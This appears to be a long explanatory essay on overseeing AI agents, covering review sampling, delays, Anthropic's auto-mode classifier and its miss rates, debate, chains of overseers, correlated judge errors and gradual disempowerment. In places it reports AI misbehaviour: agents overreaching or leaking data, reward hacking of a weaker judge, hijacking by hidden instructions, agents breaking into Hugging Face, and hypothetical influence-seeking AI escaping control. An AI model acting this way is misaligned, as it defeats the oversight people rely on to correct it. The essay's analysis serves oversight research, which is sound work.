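Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With trading halted in many funds and some shares, traders could not easily work out what a basket was worth or protect themselves against a loss. Many of them stopped trading, and some funds fell far below the value of their shares, which triggered further halts. The halts seem to have helped the trouble spread from one security to another, although they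 did not start the fall, and late openings in many shares added to the confusion.

A company whose agents depend on one another could have a similar problem. If the agent that sells its products stops while the agent that orders stock carries on, the warehouse will fill up. The company should test what its other systems do when one stops.

### When an action has left the system

A stop prevents further actions but does not reverse those already taken. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists several ways agents change things outside themselves, including sending emails, executing transactions, modifying databases and posting content. If an agent damages its owner's files, she may be able to restore a backup. But once it has sent an email, she controls only her own copy. The recipient may have read the email, forwarded it or given it to another agent that has already acted on it.

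Reversing a transaction usually requires someone else's cooperation. A shop may refuse a refund, or a fraudster may have moved the money. Often the best remaining option is to make up for part of the harm with a second action, such as an apology or a new flight at a higher price. In the conference example, the academic could accept the invitation after all, but her place might already have gone to another speaker.

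Stopping an agent may not end what it started. It may have scheduled a payment for the next day, or set up a program on a rented server that keeps running without it. Stopping it halfway through a task can also do harm. An agent changing a flight booking may have cancelled the old flight but not yet bought the new one. Whoever designs the stop therefore has to decide what counts as a safe state for each kind of task, and sometimes that will mean letting the agent finish.

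An action is much easier to hold before it leaves the owner's system. The agent can prepare an email, payment or post, while separate software controls whether it goes out. This software should not depend on the agent's judgement of whether the action is safe, since that judgement may be faulty.

### What a 9 per cent sample can catch

Organisations cannot hold everything for review, so many will check a sample. The three reviewers in the earlier example could check 90 of their company's 1,000 actions an hour, or 9 per cent. If they choose at random, a single bad action has a 91 per cent chance of escaping. When there are n bad actions, the chance that they check at least one is:

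1 − 0.91ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one bad action is 61 per cent if there are 10 and reaches 95 per cent only at 32. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad action she checks. If she recognised 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the chance of catching one would not reach 95 per cent until there were 244.

Sampling suits faults that recur, do little damage each time and can be corrected afterwards. If an agent overcharges customers by €2, competent reviewers will probably find the fault before it has cost customers €64 in total, and the company can then search its records and refund everyone. Sampling is a poor defence against a single message that reveals a confidential source, because the first failure does all the damage.

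A sample of single actions can also miss a pattern, such as the mail agent turning away mostly students. The group head would learn more from reading every decision it made in one week than from the same number scattered across a year.

The reviewers can also use their time better by checking some actions more often than others. If 40 of the 1,000 actions each hour could do serious harm, the reviewers could check all 40 and spend their other 50 reviews on the remaining 960. Every serious action would then get a review, but the reviewers would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a minor bad action only if there were 57 of them, rather than 32. This works only if somebody has correctly identified the 40.

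### Deliberate delay

Reviewing a serious action before it takes effect means delaying it. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, q the probability that someone stops a harmful action during the delay, and L the loss this prevents, the delay is worthwhile on average when:

p × q × L > cost of waiting

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs €10,000, and holding payments for a day allows staff to stop half of the frauds. The delay then saves an average of €5 per payment, so it is worthwhile if the combined cost of waiting to everyone involved is less than €5 per payment. If nobody reviews the payments during that day, the delay stops almost no fraud, but people still bear the cost of waiting.

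Delays slow the system least when they apply only to actions that people cannot reverse. At the 0.8 per cent rate that Anthropic estimated for agents' actions, 8 of the company's 1,000 actions an hour would be irreversible. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 80 minutes of work, which the three reviewers could manage. The true figure could be higher, because the 1,000 are actions that the company already considers worth reviewing.

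The people who choose a delay often make someone else wait. A bank that holds payments reduces its fraud losses, while an honest seller waits for her money. If a group head holds every message to her students until the evening, a student with a noon deadline gets his answer too late. Competition also makes delays hard to sustain, because a trading firm that pauses before each order will lose business to faster firms. The pause is likely to last only if an exchange or regulator imposes it on all of them.

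Waiting for human permission is sometimes more dangerous than letting a system act. After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the new rule in effect took Patriot out of action. The rule prevented further mistakes of the same kind, but Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

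A company defending its network against a fast attack can often avoid this dilemma by automating only the actions it can reverse. Software can disconnect an infected computer within a second, and staff can reconnect it in the morning if the alarm was false. The decision to erase the computer can wait for a person. This does not work everywhere, since disconnecting a machine that controls a hospital's equipment might do more harm than the attack.

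Whoever sets the delay must also decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For an unusual payment, the safer default is usually not to send it. With a Patriot missile battery, either firing or waiting can get people killed, so commanders have to choose the default beforehand, based on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft they expect, and change it when those expectations change.

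## Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems

At the company whose agents take 1,000 actions an hour, three people can review only 9 per cent of those actions. An AI model could check all 1,000 before they took effect, and fatigue would not affect it. If the company doubled its number of agents, it could run a second copy of the checker. Fixed limits also work at this speed, but an AI checker can take account of what the user asked for. To rely on the checker, the company has to know how often it is wrong.

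### A checker in place of permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic described how auto mode in Claude Code decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent needs no check to read files or to edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the software ends the session.

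The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive justification could not influence the classifier's decision.

Anthropic tested the quick filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from employees' work) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
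| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17 per cent is also imprecise because it represents about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

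In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By August, it had put some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, in a category that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, so the classifier does not have to infer what she meant.

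The August version of the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers missed 86 per cent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested it with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

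In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. However, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded even with all permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result.

The company could use its three reviewers in place of the slower stage. At Anthropic's rates, the quick filter would flag about 85 harmless actions an hour, and the reviewers can check 90. But almost everything they saw would be harmless, and people miss most dangerous commands under those conditions. If they reviewed only what both stages blocked, they would get about four false alarms an hour and could examine each one properly. But they would never see the 17 per cent of dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

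### Debate

Deciding whether a user has allowed a command is fairly simple, but it is harder to check work that the checker could not have done itself. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. In the paper's experiments, people who could question an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

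In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who could not find the answer herself can still recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out. Suppose the mail agent claims that a letter to a funder contains nothing confidential, and a second system replies that the third sentence comes from a student's private message. The group head then only has to check that sentence against the message.

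Recent experiments give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a real improvement, though guessing would have given 50 per cent. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not help.

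Results were mixed when AI models judged the debates: GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so long debates may be unnecessary. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

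Debate can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only about 2 percentage points higher, but accuracy did not decline with further training. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it eventually won almost every debate.

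### Chains of overseers

If an AI system is too capable for a person to oversee directly, a series of overseers might make oversight possible. People would check a modestly capable system, which would help check a slightly stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this would work.

They measured the gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseen system's rating in a particular game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

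1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

An overseer wins half the time against a system with an equal rating, and one time in 11 against a system rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues used a public ranking of models to measure general ability, then estimated how skill in four oversight games rises with general ability. In Mafia, a group tries to identify its one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, a monitor looks for a harmful function hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI system from escaping.

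Every link in the chain has to hold, so the chances multiply. Ten steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time all succeed only 35 per cent of the time. More steps also make each gap smaller, however, and this can outweigh the extra risk if the task favours the overseer. Suppose the gap in general ability is 800 points, and skill at the task rises in step with ability on both sides. Their formula then gives these chances of success for the whole chain:

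| Steps | Task favours neither side | Task favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their own games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game. It was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. The Debate figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, whereas guessing almost never wins the other games. The estimated chances fall as the gap widens.

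These figures are not forecasts for real systems, because the games are simple, the models were playing roles, and the calculation treats each step as independent. But they are low enough that a developer should measure each step before assuming that a chain will work.

### Who checks the checker?

One objection to automated oversight is that the AI system doing the checking must itself be checked. If another AI system checks it, that system needs checking too, so adding more layers only postpones the problem.

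A chain of AI checkers can end wherever people can compare a checker's decisions with answers they know by other means, even if they do not understand how the checker works. A yes-or-no classifier is much easier to grade than the agent it watches, because people can give it a thousand actions they have already labelled and count the mistakes. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic similarly before relying on it, to find out whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify its claims.

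This works well for mathematics and code, where a known answer or a set of tests can show who is right. Kenton and colleagues list tasks without such checks, including open-ended research, summaries of long records and trade-offs between values. For these, the best available standard is usually the considered judgement of several people on a sample of cases. If even experts cannot tell good work from bad, adding another AI layer does not overcome the objection.

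### When checkers make the same mistakes

A company that uses several AI checkers has less reason to trust their agreement if they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The study also used some of the models to grade the others. A grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes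 resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

If k checkers have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and the best single model did about as well as the majority vote. The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

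Newer models still seem to make many of the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. People share errors too, though apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

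Suppose a company runs two checkers and each misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss a dangerous action about 3 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss it about 11 per cent of the time. The second checker still helps, but much less than the company might expect.

Using a wider variety of models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies, because the smaller models also made more mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose how to combine the votes. A company can also add controls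 that do not depend on a language model, such as a spending limit, which will stop an excessive payment even if every checker misjudges it.

### Reading only a summary

Automated checking can leave the overseer with little to look at. Suppose the group head receives a report every evening that the mail agent sent 320 messages, the checker blocked four and nothing confidential got out. If the checker let through a message disclosing a student's illness because it did not recognise the illness as private, the report will falsely reassure the group head.

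People already rely heavily on AI agents' accounts of their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who seldom watched their agents' logs and, when they did, only skimmed them to compare what the agent had done with its own description. It also reports that the two could differ in ways that mattered.

Showing more detail does not necessarily help people catch an agent's errors. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors even when the display listed each step. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

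Nobody can read everything, so an imperfect summary may be better than an unread log. Bowman and colleagues' results support this, since their participants benefited from an assistant they knew was unreliable. But the participants could question the assistant, while the group head may only glance at the summary.

If she checks the report by opening only the four blocked messages, she may find false alarms, but she cannot find anything the checker missed. To find those misses, she has to read messages chosen at random from the whole sent folder, and she should read them before she sees the checker's verdict.

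### Does the person behind the checker still oversee the system?

A person who configures, tests and audits an automated checker can still oversee the system, but she oversees how it works in general rather than each action. Engineers who design and test anti-lock brakes oversee them in a similar way. The group head could truthfully say that she supervises how her agent handles mail, but she could not tell a student that a person had reviewed a particular message.

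Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the human overseer is most likely to lack knowledge, because she now sees the agent's work through the checker. She must be able to verify several things herself, without relying on what the agent or the checker reports.

The human overseer must be able to confirm that the AI checker covers every message that could do serious harm, and that blocking a message stops it from being sent. She can test this by having the agent try to send a forbidden message to a test address. She should also switch the checker off to see whether messages are held or go out unchecked.

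She needs to know how often the checker fails on her kind of mail. A provider's general figure is not enough, because failure rates can vary widely between tasks. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed 5.7 per cent of one kind of dangerous action and 17 per cent of another. If a checker catches all 300 varied test cases, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than one in 100 similar ones. Few human reviewers would agree to such a test, but she can rerun it on an automated checker after every update. The hard part is writing 300 realistic cases and getting people to agree on the right answers.

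A person checking an AI system's claims can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a procedure in which the person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on two error rates, one for false claims that pass a check and one for checks that the person carries out incorrectly. If these were 10 and 5 per cent, a false claim would pass one check at most 15 per cent of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3 per cent. If the three checks tended to miss the same false claims, the figure could stay close to 15 per cent.

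Finally, the human overseer must have access to the original records and be able to confirm that changing a rule changes what happens. She must also check often enough to correct a fault before it does more harm than she is willing to accept.

Most people who use auto mode with its default settings do not meet this standard. They can add rules and read the reasons for a block, but they rely on Anthropic's figure for the miss rate. They are trusting Anthropic to do most of the overseeing well. That may be reasonable for a small project that its owner can restore from a backup. An organisation that must answer for the results should run its own tests.

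Some work does not allow such a test. The group head could collect cases with agreed answers about confidentiality, but probably not about whether a letter to a disappointed student strikes the right tone. Without them, she cannot measure how often a checker misjudges tone, so she should read those letters herself before they go out.

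## Whether human control could become only formal

The group head can read her most delicate letters herself because she still knows what a good letter sounds like, and rivals gain little if the reading takes her an evening. Institutions may not keep that choice. Several writers argue that companies and governments could hand so much work to AI systems that people would still vote, sign documents and hold office but could no longer control what those institutions do.

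Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a related story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended it to the economy, culture and the state. The three accounts differ in detail, but together they support an argument with four premises:

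1. AI systems come to do most of the work that informs decisions.
2. Competition rewards organisations that review less of that work.
3. AI also shapes the measures by which people judge the results.
4. People who lose their understanding of the work need a long time to rebuild it.

### AI systems do most of the work behind decisions

Suppose a city council's planners used to forecast its income, estimate what proposals would cost and write the budget options. AI systems now do all of this, and the council members choose among three budgets the systems have drafted. They can reject all three, but to write a fourth they would need a forecast, which only the same systems can produce.

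Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in national politics, where politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. In Critch's story, companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it run their staff directly. The most automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, in what he calls a "production web". Their boards still meet, but members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

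One objection is that none of this matters if the systems are well aligned, meaning that they do what people want. If the forecasts are honest and the drafts reflect the members' priorities, the council has less work to do but still controls its decisions. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who is rarely informed loses little as long as her subordinate shares her aims.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its user is not enough, since institutions respond to people largely because they need them, not because they were instructed to. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and wage-earning customers. This gives people leverage beyond their votes and consumer choices. They compare an automated state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems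 did most of the work and generated most of the tax, a government could neglect its citizens even if every system in it followed orders.

The rentier comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway had firm democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. The reply also works best against a narrow kind of alignment, in which a system just does the task it is given. A system that looked after the council's longer-term interests would warn the members that they were losing the ability to manage without it. Governments that heard such warnings might act together, as the nuclear powers have so far done to avoid nuclear war. It is unclear whether developers can build such a system, and whether an organisation in a hurry would heed its warnings.

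### Competition rewards less review

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might even become uncompetitive. Critch compares this pressure to what happens when a group walks to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and she hurries to catch up. It makes little difference who walks in front. He tells several versions of the production web story. Managers automate first in one and engineers in another, but the story ends the same way because the pressure acts on everyone. In a further version, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract those companies, and the others have to follow or lose influence.

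This pressure matters more when review costs more. Suppose two firms start at the same size and one grows by 10 per cent a year. If the other spends enough on human review to slow its growth to 9 per cent, it still has 45 per cent of their combined size after 20 years. If review slows its growth to 5 per cent, it has 28 per cent.

Review is also likely to account for a larger share of the delay as AI gets faster. When staff take nine working days to prepare a plan and a manager takes one to check it, the check takes a tenth of the total time. If an AI system prepares the plan in an hour, the same eight-hour check takes eight-ninths of the total time.

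One objection to this premise is that firms also compete on reliability. Knight Capital lost a lot of money because it lacked controls, and a bank that leaks its customers' data will lose customers. Critch accepts that competition has raised standards in some industries, and that its effects will probably vary by industry.

But customers can reward reliability only when they notice it and it affects them. In the production web, people receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that the companies have harmed consumers. Competition on reliability can also favour removing people. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more planted commands than the human testers did, so a firm that wanted only to stop dangerous commands would spend its money on classifiers. The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that competition makes firms careless, but a weaker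 answer to the claim that it pushes people out.

### AI shapes the measures of success

The council members might accept that they no longer understand the budget and instead judge it by its results, such as reported crime and the number of complaints. Christiano worries about measures like these. Machine learning is very good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep those that work. It can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice this way. Learning to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her is much harder, because people can't quickly measure whether the help succeeded.

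Suppose that complaints to a council fall from 1,000 a month to 600. The AI system that handles them may have fixed 400 problems, or it may have made complaining so tiresome that 40 per cent of people gave up, and a chart of complaints would look the same either way. If the system also writes the residents' survey and summarises the answers, council members need someone to telephone residents to find out what happened. Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which investors try to do good with their profits but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

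Christiano expects that, for a while, people will notice bad measures and improve them. As the systems become more complex, people would need AI to improve the measures too, and would have to judge that work by some other measure. He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

AI could also improve people's understanding, which would weaken this premise. The council could have one system criticise another's budget, or ask what each option would do to rents. Kulveit and colleagues recommend several such tools, including better forecasting and AI delegates that represent people's interests. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading AI arguments helped people correct false beliefs, although they still made many mistakes.

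Christiano's argument allows for such uses but implies that they will be harder to develop than persuasive ones, because their success is harder to measure. A council can partly correct for this by buying AI systems whose output it can check. For example, it could have a system forecast last year's rents from older data and compare the forecast with the actual rents, provided the system has not already been exposed to them. The council has no similar test for advice about what kind of city its residents should want.

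### Lost understanding is slow to rebuild

People lose skills they stop using, as some doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have done. An institution can also lose the people who would have taught the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues call one cause of this loss "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over planning, they will train for something else, and employers will stop paying for training. The shortage of planners then gives the council another reason to automate.

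A council that changes its mind cannot quickly reverse this. An organisation can copy an AI system in minutes, but training a human expert takes years. If a planner takes six years to train and the last experienced planners have retired, the council will depend on the system for at least six years after deciding to stop relying on it. During that time, it will also lack people who can check whether the complaint figures are accurate.

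A sceptic could reply that societies have always governed processes that nobody fully understands, such as the economy. Most voters could not explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can remove leaders who get bad results. Ministers, as described earlier, can test experts whose work they could not do themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that such arrangements worked partly because people still did the work. Officials could use their discretion, soldiers could refuse to fire, and even a totalitarian state needed people to staff its security services. Systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Christiano concedes that the early stages of his scenario would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, or like the usual trouble of getting subordinates to do what their superiors want.

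The sceptic is right that people can steer without understanding everything. The council members need only know enough to notice bad results and have a realistic way to replace whatever is producing them. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it is narrowed to people losing these two abilities, since they never had full understanding.

### Could people take control back?

If all four premises held, the council would still debate, vote and sign the budget. Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Christiano imagines military leaders whose order is ignored and whose attempts to respond fail for the same reason. This part of his account relies on AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well until people can no longer remove them. The account by Kulveit and colleagues does not require such systems,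 because people and institutions give up control by following ordinary incentives.

People can give up control without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the current system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. The council is not permanently disempowered as long as it can cancel the contract, hire planners from elsewhere and survive a bad year.

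Kulveit and colleagues warn that using healthy institutions to rescue failing ones can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if AI takes over most paid work, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they need, but the government would gain economic power over them just as it stopped depending on their taxes.

The likelihood of the whole sequence is very hard to estimate. If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four were true. The figure could be higher because the premises are not independent, since a council without planners is also worse at checking its measures. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This was a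 personal judgement, and extinction is a much more extreme outcome than control becoming formal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, institutions would have time to train people and repair their measures.

### A test case in AI development

AI companies are a good place to look for these pressures because they use their own models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs, using the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading, or AL4, means Claude can complete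 most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in any area it measured. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent is at AL3, where AI may do large parts of a task under close human direction.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. This is a small example of the third premise, because people are relying on Claude to measure how much they rely on it. The ratings could be too high or too low.

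The absence of fully autonomous work is only partly reassuring. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. METR also thought the report relied on weak survey evidence and did not adequately support its conclusion.

About 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. As with permission prompts, that rate alone does not show how much the monitor misses. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passes about 50 cases to people. According to Business Today, it flags one or two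 transcripts in every thousand, so only about one in every one to two million reaches a person this way. Staff also see the work they supervise directly, but the index does not show how closely they look.

The second premise predicts growing pressure to review less, and Anthropic has the conditions for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint on the company's work. It cites Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts dominate. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

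1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes 60 hours to write and 40 to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, so the project runs only 2.2 times as fast. If the company also halves the review time, the total falls to 26 hours and the project runs 3.8 times as fast. Halving the review time now saves more than two-fifths of the total, up from a fifth before AI. The time needed for review is also why a company's research may speed up far less than its output of code.

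Agents could also do all the engineering for a study without producing good research. Suppose the researchers who posed the question reject the result because the experiment does not answer it. They would be using real authority, since they would know the subject well enough to say no. But they would probably have learned the subject by doing such studies themselves, and people stop getting that experience when AI leads the work.

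Anthropic has described a future in which people keep control of the direction while AI does far more of the work. The Decoder reports that in this scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for the work of 100 people, or even 1,000. If she spent a full 40-hour week reviewing it, she would have 24 minutes for what one person would have produced in a week, or 2.4 minutes in the larger case. She could still set the goals, but her ability to tell whether the work served them would depend on her tools and on how well she chose what to examine.

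### Slowing down so that understanding can catch up

In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the essay as a call for government regulation and a broader slowdown.

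A slowdown helps understanding only if it goes far enough. Suppose that a company makes 100 changes a month that its staff ought to study, and they have time for 60. After a year, 480 changes are waiting. The table shows what happens next:

| New changes per month | Effect on the backlog of 480 |
|---|---|
| 100 | Grows by 40 a month |
| 70 | Grows by 10 a month |
| 50 | Disappears after 4 years |
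| 0 | Disappears after 8 months |

Cutting the pace by 30 per cent would feel like a large sacrifice, but the staff would still fall further behind. They could also use AI tools to study more changes each month, which might achieve as much as a slowdown. Either approach fails if the company moves the staff to other work.

The main case against slowing down is that others may not. If only one company pauses, its rivals can overtake it, leaving the most capable systems with whoever cared least about pausing. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI's influence but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A delay also postpones the benefits of better models, including any help they would give people in understanding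 existing ones.

Amodei's essay drew a mixed response. Ghaffary reports that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Amodei, urged a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would manage it safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Within a week, Anthropic repeated its plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds that the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. This would not by itself slow anything down, but it could weaken the third premise at Anthropic, since outsiders could check the company's ratings against the original records.

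OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company can stop when it has a clear reason. But it may never have one if its staff lose understanding gradually. Companies could instead agree beforehand on what would require them to slow down. For example, an outside evaluator could pick 50 recent changes at random each month and ask the staff responsible to predict what would happen if each were undone. The evaluator would then undo each change in a test copy to check the predictions. If too many were wrong, the company would have to slow down until its staff could predict better.
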